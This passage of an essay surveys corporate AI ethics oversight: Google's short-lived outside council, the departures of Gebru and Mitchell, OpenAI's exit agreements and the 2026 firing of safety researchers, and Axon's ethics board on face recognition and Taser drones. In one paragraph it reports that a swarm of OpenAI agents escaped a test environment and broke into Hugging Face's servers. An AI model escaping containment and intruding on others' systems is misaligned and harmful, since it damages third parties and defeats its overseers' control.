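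The vagueness also encouraged the accusation of ethics washing. VentureBeat thought the council looked like "little more than posturing" for consumers and lawmakers. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) uses the case to illustrate how companies misuse the language of ethics, but also warns that critics who make the accusation too loosely can slip into the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing". Bryson's description of the planned first meeting is some evidence that Google wanted real criticism, but she was a member with a decision to defend. Because the council never met, there is no advice that Google can be shown to have followed or ignored.

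### Should James have been on it?

James (2019) made her own case in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, first published in the Washington Post. She had looked forward to testing her thinking against people who might disagree with her. Her foundation relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience, and was worried by reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. She rejected the charge of bigotry, and wrote that the employees' hostility reminded her of how she was treated in 1961, when she was 12 and one of two dozen Black children who integrated a white school in Richmond. Other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs.

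Bryson had more practical reasons for including James. She would have tried to change James's mind if they had sat in the same meetings. She also thought the council might have reached a consensus on the face recognition policy, and a recommendation backed by both James and her critics would have been hard for either political side to dismiss.

The employees who opposed James argued that when AI goes wrong, the harms "follow historical patterns of discrimination and exclusion", and that Google should put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions. Some AI systems have misidentified transgender people, for example. James had tweeted against what she called "the radical redefining of sex", and fairness in machine learning was on the council's agenda. If the council had discussed software that labels a transgender woman as a man, most members would presumably have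 asked how often this happened and how to fix it, but James might not have agreed that it was an error. A transgender person advising the council would have had to defend their identity before they could discuss the software.

James disputed that picture of her and wrote of her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". But the employees objected to the policies she supported, and someone who accepts everyone personally can still support a policy that leaves others without legal protection. Gregory proposed basing the board's work on international human rights law and excluding anyone with a record of discrimination. A company could state that rule in advance, although people would argue about what counts as such a record. Joy Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* study of face-analysis software, recommended that Google pay affected communities to review its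 products.

The objection to James is strong for face recognition and fairness but much weaker for political bias in search results, where her organisation was a user with a complaint. Google had asked the same eight people to advise on everything. It could instead have invited James to one meeting as a witness on conservatives' complaints about search, without giving her a seat in discussions about transgender people.

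### Outside advice after the council

After the council closed, The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) pointed out that Google still had its internal board, and the senior executives continued to rule on the hardest cases. In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), Google said it regularly sought feedback from outside experts, policymakers and civil society. A Google outline of the review process says that reviewers consult "trusted external advisors", such as human rights experts, "if necessary", which leaves Google's own reviewers to decide when to do so.

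BSR, an organisation that advises companies on human rights, assessed Google's tool for recognising celebrities in images and video while Google was developing it. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* describes a method that includes consulting people whom the product might affect and paying particular attention to the most vulnerable. Google built BSR's recommendations into the tool, and BSR's *Google's Human Rights by Design* credits the collaboration with a "significantly lower human rights risk profile". BSR was judging the results of its own advice. Still, it had a specific product to examine, could suggest changes before release, and published a summary. ATEAC's critics had asked for much of this, but BSR had no standing right to review Google's next product.

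Google has since added more technical outside scrutiny. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits Google with joining a public challenge in which outsiders tried to make AI models misbehave, and with rewarding people who report ways to attack its generative AI. Google also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group where AI companies share safety information.

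Such tests can find flaws in a model, but they don't address whether Google should sell it to the military, which was the question behind the Maven protest. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles. In 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan. Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

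## Staff who objected at Google and OpenAI

Google's outside council closed before it could criticise anything, but the company also employed critics. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, which studied the harms of AI, including the kinds of AI Google was building. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that other researchers in the field envied the team for "producing critical work that often challenged mainstream AI practices". Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models, and Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

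### What the paper argued

A language model learns from a huge collection of text to predict which words are likely to appear. Google had used one in its search engine since 2019, so *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) questioned a technology close to the company's main business. Mitchell was a co-author and signed the published version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

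"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about whether language models had grown too big. Training them takes a lot of electricity, and the paper cites an estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people likely to suffer first from climate change, such as Maldivians, mostly speak languages that the models served badly or not at all.

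More text doesn't necessarily mean more variety, because some people write far more online than others. One model learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Developers also filter the text. One filter removed every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly about sex, and could easily exclude pages written by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues worried that the models would pick up the prejudices of the people whose writing remained, and that nobody would notice because the collections of text were too large to document.

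The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning and may trust a fluent sentence that is wrong. The paper's example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs first, choose and document their data carefully, and do more research on approaches other than ever-larger models, but they did not call for a ban.

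### The review

Google's researchers needed internal clearance before sending a paper to a conference. According to AI News (2021), Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the group had shared this paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Information Age reported that employees who supported Gebru replied that the paper had been approved internally. Both accounts may be true, since Dean acknowledged in an email that somebody had approved it.

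Managers then decided the paper did not meet Google's standard for publication and told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Dean's main complaint was that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

Dean had a point about the energy estimate. In 2021, he and other Google researchers calculated that the 284 tonnes was 88 times too high for a company with data centres as efficient as Google's. His wider complaint is less convincing. A draft seen by MIT Technology Review had 128 references and mentioned the work on smaller and less biased models, but described it as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was the usual practice, Google held Gebru to a stricter standard than her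 colleagues.

People outside Google also found faults in the paper. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) objected that it blamed model size for problems that small models also have, and that it took political positions without presenting the alternatives. These are serious criticisms, but researchers normally make them by publishing a reply, as Goldberg did. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

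### How Gebru and Mitchell left

Gebru wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. According to The Next Web, she set conditions for taking her name off it and wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would "work on a last date" for her employment. Dean would not identify the reviewers. VentureBeat reported that Gebru also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, advising colleagues to stop filling in diversity paperwork because it changed nothing.

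On 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday, a vice-president replied that Google accepted her resignation. The message, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, added that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", because her email to colleagues was inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru tweeted that she had not resigned and had meant to discuss her conditions when she got back.

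Gebru's departure from Google was closer to a dismissal than a resignation. She had brought up leaving and offered to agree on a date, but Google ended her employment immediately and gave her conduct as the reason for the hurry.

By an early count in Data Center Dynamics, 415 Google employees and 521 outsiders had signed an open letter supporting her. The timing made staff more suspicious. On the same day, the US labour regulator accused Google, in a separate case, of illegally dismissing workers who had helped organise protests, according to Fortune (2020).

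Mitchell stayed on and criticised the company publicly, tweeting in January about people who keep "alienating Black women" and then look for "more Black people to like you". That month Google locked her out of its network for downloading and sharing emails about Gebru's departure, according to Business Insider's *Google fires top AI ethicist 2 months after co-leader's ousting*. Google fired her on 19 February. It told Axios that a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and "private data of other employees" (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021).

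If Business Insider is right about the emails, Mitchell's alleged offence grew directly out of the dispute over Gebru, though taking colleagues' private data would be a good reason to dismiss almost anyone. Someone gathering evidence of discrimination might copy the same files as someone leaking company secrets. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know what Mitchell took and where she sent it, but Google did not publish the findings of its review.

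### What Google changed

The Ethical AI team had asked Google to bring Gebru back at a higher level. Google instead created a new centre for responsible AI within its research division and put Marian Croak, one of its few Black executives, in charge. It announced this the day before it dismissed Mitchell, according to AFP. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* reported that Google also told employees it would adjust its policies on research and diversity. Reuters learned that month that research managers planned to revise the review process by July and were testing a questionnaire to help assess papers for risk.

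A clearer process might have prevented the quarrel about the deadline, but it would not have settled the more important disagreement over whether a manager can suppress a finding that an ethics researcher stands by.

Several people left in protest, including David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, also resigned, and Apple hired him in May 2021, according to NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell*, a collection of news reports. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google had split up a different group, the responsible innovation team, which did the first stage of its product reviews. The team's founder had left, and Google moved staff into its trust and safety department, saying this would strengthen the work.

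Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives lose interest in such a team, commercial pressures take over, and the company dissolves it in a reorganisation while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Google's changes fit parts of this pattern. But reviewers might learn more in a department that deals with abuse every day, so the reorganisation alone doesn't show that the reviews got worse.

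### OpenAI's exit agreements

Google's dispute became public because Gebru and Mitchell could talk about it. Staff who left OpenAI, however, could lose a great deal of money if they spoke publicly about disputes there.

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, a financial stake in the company. Employees earn this equity over time as it "vests", and would normally expect to keep vested equity after leaving. In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that departing employees received an agreement forbidding them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

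OpenAI's clause covered any criticism of the company, even if every fact behind it was already public. An ordinary confidentiality agreement stops a former employee from revealing how an unreleased model works, but not from saying that the company is reckless. Piper's follow-up, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that in two cases the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

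Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. But Piper found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading closely. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because former employees couldn't know that it wouldn't.

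Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on how AI would develop and be governed, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. He later said that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of highly capable AI and that only about 16 remained (Fortune, 2024). He thought those who left had individually given up as the company concentrated on products.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, but not those whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them. Former employees still had to keep the company's secrets.

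### The "right to warn" letter

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories argued that AI companies know much more about the dangers of their systems than anyone else, have financial reasons to say little, and have few obligations to tell governments. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

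1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the company's directors, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let current and former employees criticise the company openly about risks, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

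OpenAI had just stopped most of the practices that the first commitment would forbid. It told Axios that it agreed debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee led by board members (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The signatories wanted a process that went further than a company hotline by sending concerns to a regulator and an independent body at the same time as the directors, so that nobody inside the company could bury them.

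The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would in effect decide when the other routes had failed. An impatient or mistaken employee could give away a valuable secret and then claim protection. To limit this risk, the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous route once one existed, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

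Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, says OpenAI fired him in 2024 after he wrote a memo criticising its security. He says the company's stated reason was that he had leaked information by sending outside researchers a document about safety. Zvi repeats this account in *OpenAI #8* but warns that it is only Aschenbrenner's side.

### Three dismissals in 2026

Two years later, OpenAI made a similar accusation against three people at once. In July 2026 it disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators more access.

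At the end of September OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) include each employee's account of the dismissals.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
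|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during its investigation | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Helped investigate the break-in; worked on keeping AI systems easy to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not act on her request to remove it |

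All three had also spoken publicly about safety in September. In a joint letter on 8 October they denied leaking to the press and said the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and described a "pattern of misconduct" to Fortune. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, OpenAI did not say. Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either side's account.

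Some of the disagreement would be easy to resolve. OpenAI's records should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed, and whether she told the executive "within minutes" of opening the email, as she says she did. Korbak's case is harder. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the letter describes the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time". OpenAI could have had a clear general policy on sensitive information and still left Korbak to guess how it applied to an auditor the company had invited in.

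Koch (2026), who helps AI whistle-blowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Nobody outside the dispute has seen enough evidence to rule out serious misconduct by the three researchers. But even if OpenAI is entirely right about them, its refusal to explain could frighten their colleagues, who can't tell which conversations with an auditor might get them fired.

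Elon Musk's company xAI also faces such a complaint. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, sued it in June 2026, claiming that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A lawsuit can force both sides to produce documents.

### What protection they lacked

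Gebru's job was to criticise, and publishing a paper was the normal way to do it. She needed a guarantee, which tenured professors largely have, that she could publish a finding her managers disliked, or at least a way to appeal to someone who did not answer to those managers. She did not need a hotline or anonymity, because she had no secret to reveal and wanted her name on the work. Whistle-blower laws would probably have done little for the paper, because it described the general risks of a technology and accused nobody of breaking the law.

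An employee who reports a danger outside the normal channels often can't prove it without breaking a promise to the company to keep the evidence confidential. A right to publish research would be little use to them. They need someone they can safely show the evidence to, such as an ethics board, and enough financial security to survive being dismissed. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had reason to think that speaking out would cost them money they had already earned.

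The law may not help either. The "right to warn" signatories complained that whistle-blower protections focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that California protects people who report to the government or within their own company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, therefore thinks the three OpenAI researchers probably would not qualify for protection. Kim may be in a stronger position if he can show that he complained to xAI itself.

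Korbak did not fit neatly into either group of critics. He spoke to outsiders because OpenAI had asked him to, but he says he received no written explanation of what he had done wrong. Written limits on what he could tell METR would have protected both him and OpenAI's secrets.

### The companies' case

Companies have secrets worth protecting. Details of how a model works could help a competitor or an attacker, and employees are entitled to expect that a colleague won't share their private messages. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups at all. If it did, an employee could choose almost any organisation with "safety" in its name and hand over whatever they thought relevant.

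This is a reasonable defence of the rules that Google and OpenAI say their staff broke, but it does not prove that anyone broke them. It also does not justify OpenAI's exit agreements, because a confidentiality agreement alone would have protected the company's secrets.

Managers also need to be able to dismiss people who work on ethics or safety. If such staff could ignore rules on other people's data, product teams would stop sharing their work with them. Google could reasonably object when Gebru, a manager, told colleagues to stop doing the company's diversity paperwork, and it did not have to accept every condition she set. OpenAI said its work required "a high degree of trust", which is a reasonable requirement for anyone who can read an executive's email.

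In both cases, the company being criticised also decided whether its critic had misbehaved, which weakens its position. An employer with a good case can benefit from letting somebody else review it. It could suspend the employee on full pay, put the accusation in writing and let a person outside the dispute examine the evidence in confidence, without publishing any company secrets. This would take a few weeks and might occasionally keep a guilty employee on the payroll longer than necessary. The three OpenAI researchers addressed their letter to the company's existing Safety and Security Committee, but by then they had lost their jobs.

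## Axon's AI ethics board, 2018 to 2025

Outside advisers risk less than employees when they object to a company's plans, because they earn their living elsewhere. They can also resign together. On 6 June 2022, nine of the twelve members of the AI ethics board at Axon, an American police-equipment company, resigned over its plan to station Taser-armed drones in schools. Three years earlier, the board had persuaded Axon to keep face recognition off its body cameras.

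Axon was named Taser International until 2017, after the electroshock weapon it still makes. It is also the largest American producer of body cameras and runs Evidence.com, where police forces store their recordings. Axon claims that more than 95% of state and local police agencies in the United States use its technology, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. A feature Axon adds to its cameras could therefore reach most of the country's police without any legislature voting on it.

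### How the board worked

Axon set up its AI ethics board in April 2018 to advise the company on AI products. The board had no power to approve or reject them. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others. In March 2019, Axon announced three more members, including a community organiser and a former Seattle police chief (Axon, 2019). By June, the board had eleven members.

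Each member could receive up to $15,000 a year, though some declined the money or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, which drafted the board's agendas and helped prepare its reports. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. Paying members can give a company leverage over them, though a professor with a university salary can probably afford to lose the fee.

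Meetings usually took two days. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended with his engineers, so members could question the person who would make the decision. Members signed agreements to keep products in development confidential. They could discuss a product publicly once Axon announced it, but not if Axon dropped it. This rule could hide some of the board's best work, such as persuading Axon to abandon a product. But Axon agreed whenever members asked to tell reporters something the rule might have covered.

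In a set of operating principles, Axon also promised to consult the board at the earliest stages of a new product. At first its staff told the board so much about new products that their presentations left little time for discussion. In one case, members learned of a product only shortly before the meeting about it. Axon responded by sending short videos in advance and fitting the meetings to its development schedule. Employees with ethical concerns could go to a board member, Tracy Ann Kosa, or to a colleague outside the normal chain of command.

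The board also gave Axon unrequested advice. Axon started training its staff about unconscious bias after the board suggested it. The board and Axon argued for longer about how police forces used the company's products. Axon said at first that it could not dictate its customers' policies or watch for misuse. Board members replied that Axon already controlled some uses through product design, and that its real customer was the community that the police serve.

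### The civil-rights groups' letter

As the board was starting work, 42 civil-rights and civil-liberties groups sent it a letter asking it to declare certain products unethical under any circumstances, above all real-time face recognition on body cameras (EFF 2018). They argued that the technology would discourage people from joining protests and would inevitably mistake some innocent people for suspects. An officer who received a false match might also use more force than the situation required. The groups believed no policy or safeguard could reduce these risks enough.

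The groups also wanted Axon to limit misuse through its contracts, for example by taking a product away from a police force that abused it. They wanted the board to recommend against selling any product whose misuse Axon could not effectively prevent, and to review every digital product. The board soon found that it had neither the time nor the expertise to review them all, and concentrated on AI products still under consideration or in development.

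Their demand about membership was harder to meet. The groups said an ethics process would "have no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities, including survivors of mass incarceration and police violence. Axon had invited people from civil-liberties and racial-justice groups, but most declined, some partly because of the confidentiality agreements. In 2019 the board admitted that it was less diverse than it should be, and said only that it had "at least one member from affected communities".

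Those who declined kept their freedom to criticise Axon but gave up the chance to question its engineers. Their letter still had some effect. The board printed it in its first report and chose face recognition as the subject of its first public position.

### Face recognition, 2019

Axon was already developing software that finds and tracks faces in video so that police could blur people before releasing the footage. The board supported this but was concerned about face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person.

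Members considered three possible uses of face matching, chosen because they were relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a "most wanted" list. They described each use, looked for its benefits and then its drawbacks, and asked whether a better design could improve the balance between the two.

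Each case had complications. The driver would benefit if officers no longer had to take her to the station to identify her, but the board had no figures on how often officers did this. In a search for a missing person, accepting many false matches might be sensible if it reduces the risk of overlooking her. A false match with a wanted person is more dangerous, because an officer then approaches an innocent person expecting a confrontation. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show the balance between false matches and missed ones. The board added that a claim of 99% accuracy means little without details of the lighting, the distance and whether the camera was moving.

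In June 2019 the board concluded unanimously that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough" to justify its use on body cameras. It would not reconsider whether such use could be ethical until the technology was far more accurate, and equally accurate for people of different races and genders. The board also said that developers should have evidence of a real benefit and build products that police could not adapt to other purposes, and that each jurisdiction should decide openly and democratically whether to adopt the technology.

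Axon accepted the recommendation on the day the report came out, as *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reported. Smith acknowledged "serious ethical concerns" and said Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex.

Axon gave up little by agreeing. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and public opposition to the technology was growing. Axon might have made the same decision without a board, but the board gave it detailed reasons for restraint and asked it to answer them publicly, which made the decision harder to reverse quietly.

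The board had other successes. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and supported legislation to control automatic licence-plate readers, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The same statement says Axon had sometimes rejected the board's advice, but gives no examples.

### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to drones and other robots. Axon wanted to run a small pilot in which police could use the weapon only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. After more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8 to 4 in May 2022 to recommend against the pilot. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began a public report on the proposal.

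Published figures for the size of the board differ. It had eleven members in June 2019, and Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives it thirteen in June 2022. The eight-to-four vote supports a figure of twelve, which is also the number the former members give.

On 2 June, less than ten days after the shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan for Axon to develop Taser drones that would be kept ready in schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video and AI monitoring for an attack. He compared the drones to fire sprinklers. The board had never considered this use, and had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance.

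Smith had the idea before the Uvalde shooting, though the shooting may explain the timing. His 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, describes a drone that stops a shooting at a day-care centre, so he had about three years to ask the board about it. Friedman told The Markup that he "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without first consulting the board, which Axon's operating principles required.

Nine members resigned four days later. They had always known that Axon could reject their advice, they wrote, but it had now ignored its promise to consult them, and had done so in a way that struck many of them as "trading on the tragedy" of recent shootings. The vote in May supports their claim that they were not simply protesting at being overruled. Only eight members had opposed the pilot, so at least one of the nine who left had been willing to let it proceed. (An Associated Press report in Sentinel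 Colorado later counted eight resignations, but the statement has nine names.)

On the day the resignations became public, Police Magazine reported that Axon had paused the programme. Smith said that the announcement was meant to start a conversation, and that Axon's passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly". He called the school drone "an idea, not a product", and said the delivery date he had mentioned only expressed what might be possible.

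### Why the majority voted no

The former members published their reasons in January 2023. According to the summary by the Policing Project (2023), they took seriously the possibility that the drone would save lives by replacing guns. They had also drawn up strict safeguards, under which Axon would never release a drone that could fire by itself, police would have to try to calm a situation first, and no force could use the weapon without authorisation from elected lawmakers.

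Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards, but the majority voted no because they did not trust enough police forces to follow them. A rule that officers must try to calm someone down achieves little if their department never punishes those who ignore it, and Axon could not reliably know or vet the people operating its drones. The 2018 letter contains a similar argument, that Axon should not sell products whose misuse it cannot prevent. The Policing Project also cites misuse of ordinary Tasers, including on children, elderly people and people in restraints.

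The majority also feared that the drone might lead police to use force more often. An officer who might talk to someone in person could be quicker to fire when watching them on a screen in a distant control room. The board had commissioned a review of research on ordinary Tasers, which found mixed evidence on whether they raise or lower the overall use of force.

A supporter of the pilot could answer that mixed evidence is a good reason to run one. If a few well-managed forces had tried the drone under the board's own rules, the results might have shown whether police used it instead of guns or in addition to them. This argument is weaker for the school plan, which would also have placed children under permanent surveillance. The former members warned that this surveillance could lead schools to punish more pupils for minor offences, and that Black pupils were especially likely to attend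 heavily monitored schools.

Axon gave its fullest reply when a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that it stop developing the drones. According to The Markup, Axon had analysed a Washington Post database of fatal police shootings and estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of them, and might have avoided up to 72% if they also had a better handheld Taser. Axon did not explain its method when The Markup asked.

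If these estimates were even half right, the drone could save hundreds of lives a year, since American police shoot dead about a thousand people annually. But Axon's figures count situations where police could have used a drone, without showing that it would have arrived in time and worked. The figures also can't be used to assess the majority's fear about extra force, because a database of fatal shootings excludes cases where police would otherwise have used no weapon, which a drone could make worse.

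### What the resignations achieved

The resignations helped turn a private disagreement into national news. Axon paused the project after the resignations and the wider public reaction, but did not end it. By January 2023 the Policing Project was complaining that Axon was again promoting weaponised drones at its own conference. In April Axon said it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, though the idea was at an early stage. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could already distract people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September Axon told The Markup it was still exploring the Taser drone but had none for sale.

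Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as an independent group of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. This membership may be closer to what the civil-rights groups had wanted in 2018, but The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice-president led the council. The council reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year".

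The public also learned less from the council, at least at first. The Markup found neither reports by the council nor its operating principles on Axon's website, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from the site too. Axon later published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023 and covered the council's work in a broader report for 2024. Axon issued both of these itself, whereas the old board had issued its reports under its own name.

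Resignation is usually an advisory board's last resort, because members can do it only once and then lose their access. Those who resigned from Axon's board gave up their early look at new products, their meetings with Smith and a way for worried employees to reach an outsider. Threatening to resign can sometimes achieve more, since the company can still keep its advisers. In their statement, the members say they "pleaded" with Axon before the announcement, but they do not say whether they warned it that they would leave.

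If the nine had stayed, however, Axon could have kept citing a respected board after showing that it would ignore the board on a major decision, and their reputations would have helped sell its next product. The nine made that much harder by resigning together and explaining their reasons in detail. They also remained useful critics. Friedman could still speak with authority when Axon returned to face recognition, although by then he was learning about it from outside the company.

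### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, announced that they would be the first force in the world to test Axon body cameras with face recognition. The trial began the next day with up to 50 officers, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The watch list had 6,341 people police had flagged for reasons such as violence, weapons or a risk of escape, and a separate list had 724 people with serious criminal warrants. Together, the two lists named up to seven people for every thousand residents, far more than the "small subset" of wanted people that Axon's board had imagined in 2019.

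The cameras searched for matches when officers were recording during an investigation or a call. Specially trained colleagues checked possible matches later, and officers on the street did not receive the results. But the system processed the faces of passers-by within about four metres of the camera, who were not suspected of anything and had not agreed to take part. Police said they would delete images that produced no match.

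Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. He argued that face recognition had become much more accurate since 2019, that rules for overseeing it were clearer, and that testing it outside the United States would show what safeguards it needed. Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and thought neither police forces nor vendors should make such decisions alone.

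The board's conditions from 2019 offer a way to judge between them.

| What the board wanted in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, equal across groups | Axon said accuracy had improved significantly, but acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could still affect darker-skinned people more |
| Evidence of a real benefit | Police hoped for safer officers and faster investigations; the trial mainly tested whether the technology worked |
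| An open, democratic decision | The police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and did not object; police announced it a day before it began |
| Limits on how police can use it | Searches only while officers were recording, with human review of matches |

Smith has a point about field research. The board itself said that accuracy on good photographs is a poor guide to accuracy with a moving camera, so somebody would eventually have to test the system in realistic conditions. Withholding the matches from officers on patrol also reduced the risk that a false match would lead to violence. However, Axon could have learned much about accuracy by asking volunteers to walk past the cameras. Scanning the public required stronger justification, and Friedman was right that people in Edmonton had little chance to debate it first.

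The trial's legal basis was also in dispute. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement and said they should have waited for her to review it, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied that the rules only required them to submit it.

The results were still not public in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week and that police had asked for three more weeks in January, but it was unclear whether they got them. The police commission's chair said the police would report on the trial before taking any further step. That month Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called it probably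 the "most high risk" algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

The board's success on face recognition therefore lasted about six and a half years, until Axon tested the technology on the public. That success was always conditional, because the board objected mainly to the technology's faults at the time and left open whether to rule out real-time matching permanently, as the civil-rights groups had wanted. Axon might well have refused a permanent ban. But an objection based on poor accuracy weakens as accuracy improves, and someone has to judge when it has improved enough.

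The board had intended to make that judgement itself and promised in 2019 to return to the question once the technology was good enough, but it no longer existed by 2025. When Global News asked about police use of AI, Axon pointed to its principles and its new council, but the reply quoted in *‘Need to do things differently’* (2026) does not mention what the council thought of the trial.

Better cameras may also remove a practical obstacle to continuous face scanning. In 2019 the board noted that batteries could not power scanning throughout an officer's shift, so an officer would have to start each search. A department could then require a reason or a supervisor's approval for each one. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a body camera with 20% more battery life than the last generation and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon did not mention face recognition in the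 announcement, but said the extra power is partly for AI features it has yet to develop.

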